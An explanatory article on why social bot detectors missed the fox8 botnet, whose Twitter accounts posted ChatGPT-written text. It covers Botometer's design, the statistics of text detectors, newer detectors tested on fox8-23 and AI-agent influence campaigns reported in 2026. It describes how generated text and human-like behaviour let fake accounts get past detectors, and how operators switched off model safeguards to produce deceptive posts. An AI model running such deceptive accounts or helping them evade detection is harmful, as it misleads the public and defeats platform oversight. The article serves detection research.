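# Why social bot detectors fail on accounts run with large language models

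## What do bot detectors measure, and what is an LLM-powered account?

Bot detectors estimate whether software or a person runs a social media account. One of the most widely used is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter (now X). In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) ran it on 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT, and it rated almost all of them human. Both had worked on Botometer and were not surprised by the result. A Botometer score reflects how closely an account resembles bots that the tool's developers had already collected, and these accounts were of a newer kind.

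### Automation, AI authorship and coordination

A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. Many accounts mix human and automatic posting. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues, 2023) places these "cyborg" accounts between human and bot accounts, and gives the example of a celebrity whose posts go out through scheduling software.

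Researchers disagree about how to classify such accounts, which affects how accurate a detector appears. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who criticised Botometer for its high error rates, counted every account of an American or German politician as human. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, replied that media teams often run these accounts with scheduling tools. If so, some of Botometer's apparent errors were correct detections.

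A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to write new text in response to instructions. An LLM-powered account is a social bot whose posts or replies come from such a model. Older bots mostly followed fixed instructions to spam, follow other accounts or amplify a chosen message. As Yang and Menczer point out, those bots could rarely keep up a realistic persona or hold a conversation, but a language model makes both easy.

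Three properties are easy to run together here: automation, AI authorship and secret coordination. Each can occur without the others.

- A weather bot that fills the hourly temperature into a template is automated, but no language model writes its posts and it hides nothing.
- A person who polishes posts with ChatGPT publishes text that a model partly wrote, from an account that no software runs.
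- A team of paid human trolls who push one message under invented names is coordinated, and it may use neither automation nor AI.

A botnet is a group of automated accounts that one operator coordinates. In a botnet of LLM-powered accounts, a language model also generates the content. An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape what a public believes or does, and it can use any mix of automation, coordination and language models. Because a bot detector looks for automation, even a flawless one would flag a harmless weather bot but not a team of human trolls.

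### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer is an account-level detector, which means it rates a whole account from its profile, activity, contacts and posts. It uses supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples which combinations of traits separate one group from another.

Annotators sorted some of the labelled examples by hand. Researchers collected others by buying fake followers from vendors and by setting up "honeypot" accounts, which do so little that anyone who contacts them is probably a bot. Still others came from botwiki, a source of self-declared bots. The collections that Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues list range in size from 62 political bots to almost 18,000 spam bots.

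For each account, the software then computes more than 1,000 numerical traits, or features. They cover the profiles of the account and its contacts, the network of retweets and mentions, and the timing, content and sentiment of posts. Examples include the ratio of accounts followed to followers, how much the gaps between posts vary, and the variety of words in the posts.

A classifier called a random forest turns the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies the account as "bot" or "human" through a branching series of tests on the features. The score is the share of trees that classify the account as "bot".

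Up to version 3, one forest learned from all the bots together. Version 4, which came out in September 2020, keeps that general classifier and adds specialists. According to CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the announcement from the research group behind the tool, these cover six types:

- fake followers
- spammers
- financial bots, which post about stocks using ticker symbols
- self-declared bots
- "astroturf" accounts, which are mostly political bots
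- a mixed class for everything else

Each specialist learns from the bots of its own type and an equal number of human accounts.

The final score comes from the most confident classifier. Call the general classifier's score *s*₀ and the specialists' scores *s*₁ to *s*₆, all between 0 and 1. A low *s*₀ is strong evidence of a human, so the software compares 1 − *s*₀ with the highest specialist score. It uses *s*₀ if 1 − *s*₀ is larger, and the specialist score if that is larger. Suppose the general classifier gives an account 0.2 and the spammer specialist gives it 0.7, the highest of the six. The final score is 0.2, because 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is more than 0.7. If the spammer specialist had given it 0.9, the final score would have been 0.9. Users see the score on a scale from 0 to 5 and choose their own cut-off; Yang and Menczer used 2.5.

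This procedure does not test whether a language model wrote the posts. The detector could use content features to identify machine-written text only if it had already learned from the labelled bots to associate some trait of such text with automation.

### Why unfamiliar bots pass as human

Four measures describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of bots that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The *false positive rate* is the share of human accounts that it flags. *AUC* (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off score, is the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

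Precision depends heavily on how common bots are. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 bots and 495 humans, so its precision is about 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%.

Version 4 of Botometer reached an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, which trains a classifier on part of a collection of accounts and tests it on the rest. The test accounts are new to the classifier, but they include the same kinds of bot it was trained on.

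Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also ran a harder test by training a classifier on one dataset and trying it on another. Precision and recall both tended to fall, with recall falling further. The loss came from bots in the unfamiliar dataset, which received lower scores, closer to those of human accounts. Human accounts scored low whichever dataset they came from.

The paper's explanation is that humans look much alike across datasets, whereas each type of bot has its own distinctive traits. Fake followers follow aggressively, so the ratio of accounts followed to followers identifies them. Traditional spambots advertise products and use a lot of adjectives. A classifier that has learned to look for those traits labels a bot that lacks them as human by default.

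Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *LOBO*, short for "leave one botnet out". They gathered more than 1.5 million bots of about 20 types, ranging from accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels to accounts that spammed job offers. Their best classifier was right about 98% of the time when trained and tested on a mixture of all types. They then retrained the classifier without one type and tested it on that type. They drew 500 accounts from each sufficiently large type so that the largest botnets would not dominate, and repeated the exercise 100 times.

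On average, the classifier caught 57.5% of bots of a type missing from its training data, compared with 94.3% when the training data included that type. The detection rate for missing types varied widely. It was 98% for one botnet but below 3% for three others, and it was 0.7% among accounts that retweeted an Italian political candidate.

Retraining on a few examples improved detection of some of these bots. Eight examples of the Italian retweeters raised detection from under 1% to 72%, and 32 raised it to 95%. Other types were harder, and detection of one group of traditional spambots was only 82% after 256 examples. Retraining can work, but someone has to find and label the new bots first.

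Echeverría and colleagues also ran the then-current version of Botometer on up to 1,000 accounts of each type. It flagged 99% of the Italian retweeters, which their own classifier missed when it had no examples of them. But it flagged only 2.75% of the "Bursty Bots", which had no followers, posted a few links right after they were created and then stopped posting. Even a simple bot that doesn't convincingly imitate a person can evade a detector if it is unlike the bots in the detector's training data.

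Version 4 was meant to fix this, and it helped. Across six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% under version 3 to 84%, and precision from 52% to 64%. Two of the six shared some bots with the training data, so the gain on new types is less certain. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on the choice of datasets. A specialist classifier can also only cover a type of bot that somebody has collected. The version that Yang and Menczer tested was trained before ChatGPT came out, and its developers had not designed it to detect LLM-powered accounts.

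### Text detectors and coordination detection

Two other families of tools use different evidence. A text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Most are classifiers trained on human and machine writing, and they need only the text as input, as long as there is enough of it. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, required at least 1,000 characters on its web page because it was less accurate on shorter passages. GPTZero, a commercial detector, required 250. A standard tweet holds at most 280 characters, and many are far shorter.

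The shortage of text becomes a bigger problem as language models get better at imitating human writing. In theoretical work cited by Yang and Menczer, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that detection remains possible as long as machine and human writing differ statistically, but that detectors need more text as the difference shrinks.

Watermarking is another way to detect text written by a model. The model's owner builds a hidden statistical signal into everything the model writes, for instance by slightly changing how often it uses certain words, and a matching tool looks for that signal. This requires the owner's cooperation. Paraphrasing can weaken the signal, and someone who runs an open-source model can remove it. Even a perfect text detector would show only whether a model wrote the text, so it would flag a person who polishes posts with ChatGPT as well as an LLM-powered account.

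Coordination detection looks for accounts run by the same person or group. It needs data on many accounts, which it compares on features such as when they post, what they retweet and which links they share, and it then groups those that are suspiciously similar. It doesn't need labelled examples of bots, so new types of bot are less of an obstacle. It can also catch botnets whose members look normal individually, which an account-level detector would miss.

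It is difficult to decide which similarities between accounts are suspicious. Fans of one football club also share links and retweet the same posts, so an analyst has to pick a kind and degree of similarity that independent users would rarely reach. Yang and Menczer note that researchers define similarity differently from study to study, and that methods with high precision in one case often transfer poorly to another. A positive result also does not show that software is involved, since a paid troll team may be as synchronised as a botnet.

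### What Botometer offers today

Botometer has changed since version 4. The original tool fetched an account's recent data from Twitter and scored it on the spot. Its successor, Botometer X, returns scores that Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) calculated in advance from data it collected before June 2023, as OSoMe announced in June 2024 in its software notes, *Botometer X Python API*.

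The archived scores also come from BotometerLite, a simpler model designed for rating accounts in bulk. It uses only the information in a user's profile and does not analyse the text of posts.

However, Indiana University's undated catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, states that users can also calculate new scores from data they supply. They must obtain that data themselves, which became harder once Twitter ended free access for researchers. OSoMe's *Open Source* page, recent enough to include code for a 2026 conference paper, still lists the Botometer software but mentions no return to live scoring. It lists separate projects for detecting AI-powered bots from the content of their posts. Anyone who looks up an account in Botometer X today gets a rating of its profile as it stood in the first half of 2023 or earlier, and accounts opened after that have no archived score.

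## How was the fox8 botnet found, and why did the detectors miss it?

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet because its operator let the accounts post ChatGPT's refusals; no detector led them to it. They released the study as a preprint in July 2023 and published the journal version, with an identical abstract, in May 2024.

### A search for refusals

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse requests that break its usage policies, such as requests for hateful content or tailored financial advice. In 2023 these refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model". If a bot's software posts all of the model's output to Twitter without review, it posts the refusals too. The result is a self-revealing post, which contains the model's own description of itself as an AI.

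Two Twitter users, @conspirator0 and @jsrailton, gave Yang and Menczer the idea of searching for that phrase. The search covered 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Of 100 accounts the researchers checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting something ChatGPT had written. The phrase alone would therefore have had a precision of only about 24% as a bot detector.

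During the check, the researchers noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites (fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news). The sites looked like news outlets, but they named no editorial staff, took all their articles from publishers such as Vox and Forbes, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The three domains were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023 and shared an IP address. One anonymous owner probably controlled them, according to *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT* (Hendrix, 2023).

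Yang and Menczer then selected every account that linked to any of the three sites. They named these 1,140 accounts fox8 and used the remaining 7,972 accounts from the search as a comparison group. The two groups add up to the 9,112 accounts the search found, so every fox8 account in the study must have posted the phrase at least once. If the operator also ran accounts that never posted it, the study did not count them, and the botnet was larger than 1,140.

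### Ordinary accounts, unusual group

Individually, the accounts looked unremarkable. On average they had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had tweeted about 150 times. Most were more than seven years old. Many occasionally posted selfies, which the operator took from Instagram and other sites. Their profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, as did most of their favourite hashtags and the accounts they promoted. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

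The bots also mixed different kinds of activity, whereas a spammer or a fake follower usually does one thing far more than a person would. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes.

As a group, the accounts looked much less natural. The fox8 accounts divided their activity in similar ways, while human accounts varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that one program chose each account's next action, using the same probabilities for all of them. Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet and was followed by about 14, with little variation. In ordinary networks, a few accounts have many followers and most have few.

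The accounts also interacted with one another unusually often. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, against 0.016% in the comparison group. That group is a fairly demanding baseline because its members had all posted the ChatGPT phrase and many shared an interest in AI, whereas random Twitter users would hardly ever have replied to one another. Retweets followed a similar pattern.

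The recent tweets of the fox8 accounts included 1,205 self-revealing posts, which give some idea of the operator's instructions. About 81% came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. Another 12% came from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter to answer a particular tweet. These posts were often replies, which suggests the operator was using ChatGPT to hold conversations. Because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, the proportions do not show that most of the botnet's output was hateful.

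The botnet's influence is less clear. Menczer wrote in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that the bots tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm and gained significant numbers of followers. The preprint's average of 74 followers, about 14 of them fellow bots, only modestly supports that.

### The fox8-23 dataset

To test detectors, Yang and Menczer also needed human accounts, so they drew 285 at random from each of four older collections labelled by human annotators, 1,140 in total. Researchers had gathered those accounts' tweets years before ChatGPT came out, so a language model was unlikely to have written any of them. Their institute, the Observatory on Social Media, released the combined set of bots and humans, called fox8-23, in August 2023 as the *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023).

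Because fox8-23 uses old tweets, its two halves differ in date and subject as well as in who wrote them, so a classifier could separate them without recognising generated text. It could also use the refusals, because every bot in the set had posted one. *POLAR* (2026), for example, uses the dataset as a "sanity check" for a method that contrasts phrases like "as an AI" with casual ones like "lol".

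The human half is also unsuitable for testing Botometer. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) lists all four of the older collections in Botometer's training data, so the tool was trained on those accounts with the label "human". Yang and Menczer reported Botometer scores only for the bots, so their test measures recall but not the false positive rate or AUC.

### What the detectors found

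With a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5, the most common choice in research, Botometer's recall was close to zero. The scores from its specialist classifiers did no better. The fox8 bots did not closely match any of the bot types that version 4 was trained to recognise.

Yang and Menczer then tried two text detectors. Both needed more text than a tweet provides, so the researchers combined each account's tweets. They left out retweets, which other people had written, and anything not in English.

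GPTZero estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a language model wrote a text, and its makers recommended a cut-off of 0.65. Its scores for the fox8 posts were all near zero, both for whole texts and for single sentences. This was true even of the self-revealing posts, which identify their author as an AI.

OpenAI's own classifier, which scored texts from 0 to 100, also rated most of the combined tweets near zero. Combining tweets from different occasions may have made them harder to classify, so the researchers bypassed the website's 1,000-character minimum and submitted tweets one by one. Self-revealing tweets then typically scored very high, but the other tweets' scores spanned the whole range.

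OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, in the company's own tests on English text, the classifier labelled only 26% of AI-written passages "likely AI-written" and gave the same label to 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Even so, its scores for single tweets carried some information, and Yang and Menczer tried to build an account-level detector from them by averaging the scores of each account's tweets. On fox8-23, the bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. The best cut-off was 52.7, which gave an F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

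F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high, and 1 is perfect.

The detector had an F1 of 0.84, but it probably flagged about a third of the humans as bots while catching nearly all the real bots. The bots' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 9.7 for the humans. If both sets of averages followed a bell curve, about 97% of the bots and 34% of the humans would score above the cut-off of 52.7. Precision would then be about 74%, and F1 would be 0.84, the same as the reported value. The researchers had also chosen the cut-off to suit this dataset, which tends to inflate the result.

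### The test on random accounts

Yang and Menczer next tried the method on ordinary Twitter users. They sampled 4,000 accounts that had tweeted between 8 and 14 May 2023, of which 3,870 were still accessible a few days later. Only 1,986 of those had a recent tweet that was in English and not a retweet, so the method could not score the other half.

It flagged 815 of the 1,986, or 41%. The researchers examined the profiles, tweets and contacts of the 250 highest-scoring accounts and looked for signs of coordination. Only a few looked suspicious, and the researchers could not firmly attribute the content of any of them to a language model. Many of the 250 had only one or two very short tweets to score. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, higher than the average fox8 bot.

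The check shows that a high score was poor evidence of a bot. It is weaker evidence of how many of the 815 were bots. The fox8 accounts clustered around 58, so similar bots would mostly have scored in the upper 50s and low 60s, and some could have fallen below the top 250.

The main reason for the collapse is that bots made up half of fox8-23 but are probably a small minority on Twitter. The earlier illustration had 100 bots among 10,000 accounts and a detector with 90% recall. With other false positive rates, its precision changes sharply:

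| | 30% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Humans flagged, out of 9,900 | 2,970 | 99 |
| Precision | about 3% | about 48% |

At a false positive rate of 30%, close to what the fox8-23 figures imply, 97 of every 100 flagged accounts are human. Even at a rate of 1%, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are human.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) had made a similar argument about Botometer in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They pointed out that any cut-off score contains an assumption about how common bots are, so researchers who use one to count bots are partly measuring their own assumption. They inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and found no malicious social bots. In *Botometer 101*, the tool's developers accused some unnamed critics of cherry-picking small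 samples with high error rates. With fox8, Botometer made the opposite error and classified real malicious bots as human.

### What caused Botometer's miss?

Yang and Menczer suggest that Botometer missed the fox8 accounts because they behaved much like people and because its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave open how much the generated text mattered. The study can't measure this because it doesn't include a matched botnet with the same sort of accounts, activity and connections but with posts that no language model had written. If Botometer caught such a botnet but missed fox8, the text would be the likely cause.

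There is good reason to doubt that the text was the only cause, because Botometer had missed other bots almost as badly before, including the Bursty Bots. In the same 2018 tests, Echeverría and colleagues found that it flagged only 7.67% of a sample from DeBot, a service that lists accounts as bots when the timing of their posts is suspiciously similar. Some of those accounts may have been human, since DeBot is itself a detector. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer missed 60.7% of the bots listed on Botwiki. These results show that bots could get past Botometer without a language model, although all the tests used versions older than version 4, which missed fox8 but recognises more types of bot.

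The histories of the fox8 accounts may also have helped them avoid detection. Botometer's features include an account's age and its ratio of accounts followed to followers. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared these traits in 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. The bot accounts were about four years old on average, and the human accounts were between six and seven. The bots followed about 15 accounts for every follower they had, and the humans followed about 1.5. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, and on average they followed about twice as many accounts as followed them. They resembled Katyal's human accounts on both measures, but their small followings were closer to those of the bots.

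Katyal also tested changing only the text. He used simple rules to make the bots' tweets look more human, for example by limiting links and hashtags and removing long runs of capitals. The AUC of a text-based classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal instead shifted the text measurements directly towards human values, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier based on account history was unaffected because it did not use the tweets' text.

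This experiment is weak evidence about fox8, because it used rewriting rules in place of a language model and its text classifier saw only a profile description and one tweet per account. Still, it suggests that generated text could have helped the accounts avoid detection by removing textual clues. Botometer would then have depended on other clues, several of which also suggested a human.

The text and the behaviour are hard to separate because more than a third of the bots' tweets were replies, and a language model makes it much easier to write replies that fit the conversation. Some of the human-like activity may therefore have depended on ChatGPT, although the retweets, stolen selfies and old accounts did not. The safest conclusion is that Botometer missed an unfamiliar kind of bot that used generated text, but it is unknown how much the text contributed to the miss.

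### One careless operator

Fox8 is one botnet on one platform, and researchers could find it only because whoever ran it made the avoidable mistake of posting the language model's refusals. Menczer later called the coders "a bit sloppy". A basic keyword filter would have caught most of the refusals, and an open-source model without safeguards would have produced few. Yang and Menczer think fox8 is probably "the tip of the iceberg". Their suspicion is reasonable, but the search could not find more careful operators, so its results can't be used to estimate how many there are.

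The researchers also cannot prove that ChatGPT wrote every post. A refusal is strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote that tweet, but weaker evidence that it wrote the account's other tweets. Some of those may have come from a template or a person, and a text detector would be right to give them low scores. GPTZero's low scores on the refusals themselves are much more likely to be errors.

The researchers identified the rest of the group by its coordination. The accounts' shared links, uniform follow network and similar mix of activity stood out only when the researchers compared the accounts with one another.

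Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns can expose such accounts, but they identified the patterns after the search for refusals had narrowed Twitter to 9,112 accounts. They did not test whether a coordination detector run on a wider population would find fox8 without that search, or how many innocent groups it would flag.

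## Does the failure hold beyond fox8, and do newer detectors fix it?

Botometer's near-zero recall on fox8 is an extreme result. In an early test on LLM-powered accounts from another site, two detectors performed only slightly worse than usual. Several newer detectors identify the fox8 accounts well, including some trained without any fox8 bots. However, success on one botnet from 2023 is weak evidence about how well they detect today's bots.

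### A smaller drop on Chirper

Chirper is a Twitter-like site where a language model runs every account. Each account starts from a user's description of a character, and in 2023 ChatGPT controlled its posts, replies and follows. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, collected Chirper accounts between April and June 2023 and tried two detectors that rely mainly on profiles and individual posts.

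On humans and older bots from an existing Twitter dataset, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.757 and 0.855. With LLM-powered accounts, the scores fell by only 0.049 and 0.028, to 0.708 and 0.827. An F1 score of 0.708 requires a recall of at least about 55%, far above Botometer's recall on fox8.

The two results are compatible, partly because the detectors may have differed in whether they were trained on the kind of bot being tested. Botometer's developers trained it before anything like fox8 existed. Li and colleagues do not state whether they retrained their two detectors on Chirper accounts. If they did, they measured how well a detector recognises a kind of bot it was trained on.

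The Chirper accounts were also less well disguised, since nobody had designed them to pass as people among real Twitter users. Their posts kept returning to their assigned characters. About 58% shared a keyword with the account's profile description, compared with 10% for human Twitter users and 33% for older bots. The accounts also reacted less to news. When the Wagner group's revolt in June 2023 raised the number of tweets about Russia from about 500,000 a day to nearly 3.5 million, Chirper's output on the subject stayed at about 110 posts a day.

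Large differences between botnets are normal in any case, as Echeverría and colleagues had found with older bots.

Other experiments fall between the two results. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that LLM-assisted changes to bot accounts cut existing detectors' performance by up to 29.6%. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this figure as an evasion rate in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*.

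Detectors other than Botometer also fail on fox8. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained four standard classifiers on profile data from 13 older datasets and tested them on fox8-23. One was a random forest, the method Botometer uses. The classifiers' macro-F1, which averages the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans, was between 23% and 36%, worse than random guessing.

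### Why single posts are hard to judge

A text detector doesn't use an account's behaviour, so unfamiliar behaviour can't affect its results. But it has to identify a model's writing from a few dozen words. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tests how well this works by comparing 505,159 model-generated posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, with human tweets written before March 2022.

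Some of the posts came from standard models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Others came from fine-tuned versions, which had been given extra training on ordinary tweets. In the detectors' test sets, humans wrote half the posts and AI wrote the other half, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Share of posts judged correctly | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
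| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero's 94.5% is a large change from 2023, when it gave the fox8 posts scores near zero. The product may have improved, or the newer posts may have been easier to recognise. Its accuracy on text from standard GPT-4o also ranged from 62% to 95%, depending on the researchers' instructions to the model.

The 250 human readers, recruited online, did little better than chance at identifying the fine-tuned model's posts, so user reports are unlikely to make up for a weak detector.

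Standard GPT-4o was easy to detect because it had a recognisable style. Its posts were longer than people's and contained far more emojis, but fewer links and mentions of other users. The fine-tuned version's posts were much closer to people's on most of these measures, which gave a detector fewer differences to use.

The researchers trained the detector in the first row of the table on posts from the same model it had to detect. A real defender probably couldn't do this, because an operator can keep a fine-tuned model private. When Dawkins and colleagues trained a detector on posts from standard GPT-4o and tested it on posts from the fine-tuned version, it was right 50.5% of the time.

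A private model also causes problems for detectors that need little or no training. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, uses a language model to measure how predictable the words in a text are, because models tend to produce words they rate as likely. It works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. On posts from one fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, its AUC was 0.80 with that model's own probabilities and at most 0.69 with those of the other models the researchers tried, including closely related ones.

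Short posts make detection harder because each word provides only slight evidence about who wrote it, so a detector needs many of them. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate model had an AUC of 0.92 on Reddit and Telegram messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those of more than 150.

### Why averaging an account's posts works better

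In June 2026, Trokhymovych and colleagues, including Menczer, published a study using training data meant to resemble the work of a real bot operator. They took conversations in 17 languages and had two language models write what a particular user might have posted at the same point in the discussion. They then used about 264,000 pairs of real and generated messages to train three existing language models as text detectors.

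They tested these detectors on fox8-23, which they had not used for training. They first scored single posts and then averaged the scores of each account's posts:

| AUC on fox8-23 | Single posts | Account averages |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing text detectors | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| New detector built on mBERT | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| New detector built on XLM-RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| New detector built on Gemma 3 | 0.722 | 0.941 |

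Even the new detectors were mediocre at classifying single posts. This may be partly because fox8-23 labels which accounts are bots, but not which of their posts a model wrote. The best new detector did much better on whole accounts, reaching an AUC of about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account.

The improvement follows from basic statistics. Suppose that the scores of bot posts and human posts both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and call the gap between their averages *d* standard deviations. For single posts, this gives

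AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.82, so the two curves overlap heavily.

Averaging *n* independent posts leaves the gap between bots and humans unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the gap grows from *d* to *d*√*n* standard deviations. With 20 posts, it is about 3.7 standard deviations, and the AUC rises to about 0.995.

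The observed figure of 0.97 is lower, and is about what 10 independent posts would give under the same assumptions. The likely reason is that posts from one account are not independent. If a person writes in a formal style that the detector tends to classify as AI, most of their posts will score too high, and averaging more of them won't correct the error. Even a correlation of about 0.05 between the scores of any two posts by the same account would make 20 posts only as informative as about 10 independent ones.

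This could also explain why the three new detectors performed so similarly on single posts but not on accounts. The one built on Gemma 3 had the highest AUC on posts and the lowest on accounts. Perhaps its errors were more consistent within each account, so fewer cancelled out.

Yang and Menczer had tried the same averaging in 2023 with OpenAI's classifier, and the method failed on ordinary Twitter users. The new detectors are much better, but some of the same problems remain. Many accounts have too few posts to average, and an operator who mixes generated posts with human-written ones would lower the account's average score. Bots are also so rare that even the best of these detectors could flag more humans than bots.

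### Retrained account-level detectors

Another approach is to retrain detectors that look at the whole account. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined three kinds of evidence:

- profile information, such as the account's description, creation date and number of followers
- the order in which the account posts, replies and retweets, including how repetitive that sequence is
- the scores that two text detectors, one of them Fast-DetectGPT, give to its tweets

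TRACE-Bot was trained on 60% of fox8-23, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. It classified 98.46% of the test accounts correctly, or 449 of 456. It also reached 97.50% accuracy on BotSim-24, a dataset that combines human accounts with LLM-powered bots from a simulated social network.

These results show that a detector can learn to recognise a botnet once somebody has found and labelled it. The new design was not essential for that, because several older detectors also scored above 96% when Wang and colleagues retrained them on fox8-23. One of these, published by Mou and Lee in 2020, was right about 96% of the time on fox8-23 but only 63% on BotSim-24.

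TRACE-Bot's high scores also depended little on recognising AI-written text. When Wang and colleagues removed everything except the profile information, its accuracy was still 98.46% on fox8-23 and rose to 99.00% on BotSim-24. With only the tweet data, accuracy was 82% on fox8-23 and 80% on BotSim-24.

### What a high score on fox8-23 means

Profiles may distinguish bots from humans so well on fox8-23 because the two groups of accounts differ in date and subject. Wang and colleagues describe one bot whose profile had hashtags such as "Web3" and "SBF", the initials of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Few people would have used those terms when researchers collected the human accounts, in 2019 or earlier.

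This explanation is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test which profile details their detector used. A test with human accounts from 2023 that also discussed cryptocurrency would be much more informative.

Earlier datasets had similar weaknesses. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that very simple rules based on a few features came close to the best published results on most of the Twitter bot datasets then available. Detectors trained on those datasets, even on several combined, performed poorly on others. The paper attributes the high scores largely to how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts.

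Two of the 2026 studies tested on fox8-23 without training on it, which is a stronger check. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained only on Reddit and Telegram messages, so their detectors could not have learned the quirks of fox8-23. The bots' refusals can't explain much of the result either, because the 1,205 self-revealing posts make up less than 1% of the bot tweets in the dataset, too few to affect an account's average much.

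The objection still partly holds, because differences in date and subject could help a detector by accident. For example, if tweets about cryptocurrency resemble generated text more than everyday chat does, the bots will score higher whether a person or a model wrote their posts.

In the second study, Qiao and colleagues, whose standard classifiers had failed badly, tested their own detector, MGDIL. A language model first summarises the themes, mood, tone, style and purpose of an account's posts. MGDIL then learns from these summaries and the profiles rather than the posts themselves, and its training discourages it from relying on anything that reveals which dataset an account came from. It learned from the same 13 older datasets as the standard classifiers, yet it classified 96.42% of the fox8-23 test accounts correctly.

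The study's scores suggest that about 80% of the test accounts were bots. If so, labelling every account a bot would have been right about 80% of the time. Three of the four collections that supplied the human half of fox8-23 were also among the 13 training datasets. Removing the human accounts that came from those three would leave a test set of exactly 80% bots, so the researchers may have excluded them to keep the test fair, though they don't say they did.

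MGDIL's macro-F1, which is less sensitive to such an imbalance, was also high, at 94%. It therefore did far better than the standard classifiers, even though its training data contained no fox8 bots. By contrast, when Qiao and colleagues simply asked a newer language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to classify the accounts, it was right about 40% of the time.

Even so, fox8 may be an unusually easy target for a detector that uses the topic and tone of posts. The summaries show that fox8's bots were more emotional and aggressive than the human accounts, which fits the operator's many requests for hateful content. On TwiBot-20, a general collection of Twitter accounts from before ChatGPT, MGDIL's accuracy was only 80%. A botnet with a milder tone and more varied subjects might be harder to detect than fox8.

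Trokhymovych and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Detectors that do well on the fox8 bots may struggle with more advanced ones, because the fox8 bots used a language model from 2023 and had openly revealed themselves. In their study, posts from the larger of the two language models were harder to detect. They expect that developers will have to keep retraining detectors on text from the latest models.

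None of these three 2026 studies tested its detector on LLM-powered accounts newly found on a live platform. The only LLM-powered accounts from a real platform that they tested came from fox8 and were about three years old.

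## What does the failure mean for platforms facing influence operations?

In 2026, platforms, AI companies and US officials exposed several influence operations that used, or may have used, language models. None of the public reports credits a tool like Botometer or GPTZero with the discovery, although some do not explain the method.

### Campaigns exposed in 2026

In September the *New York Times* published an investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*. It describes campaigns run by AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks on their own. According to US officials, groups in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The groups used Chinese open-source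 models and usually turned off the safeguards against such use.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials and security researchers, who called the campaigns crude and did not say publicly which signals exposed them. The article says almost nothing about the Chinese campaign except that the state backed it. Other sources describe two of the other campaigns in more detail.

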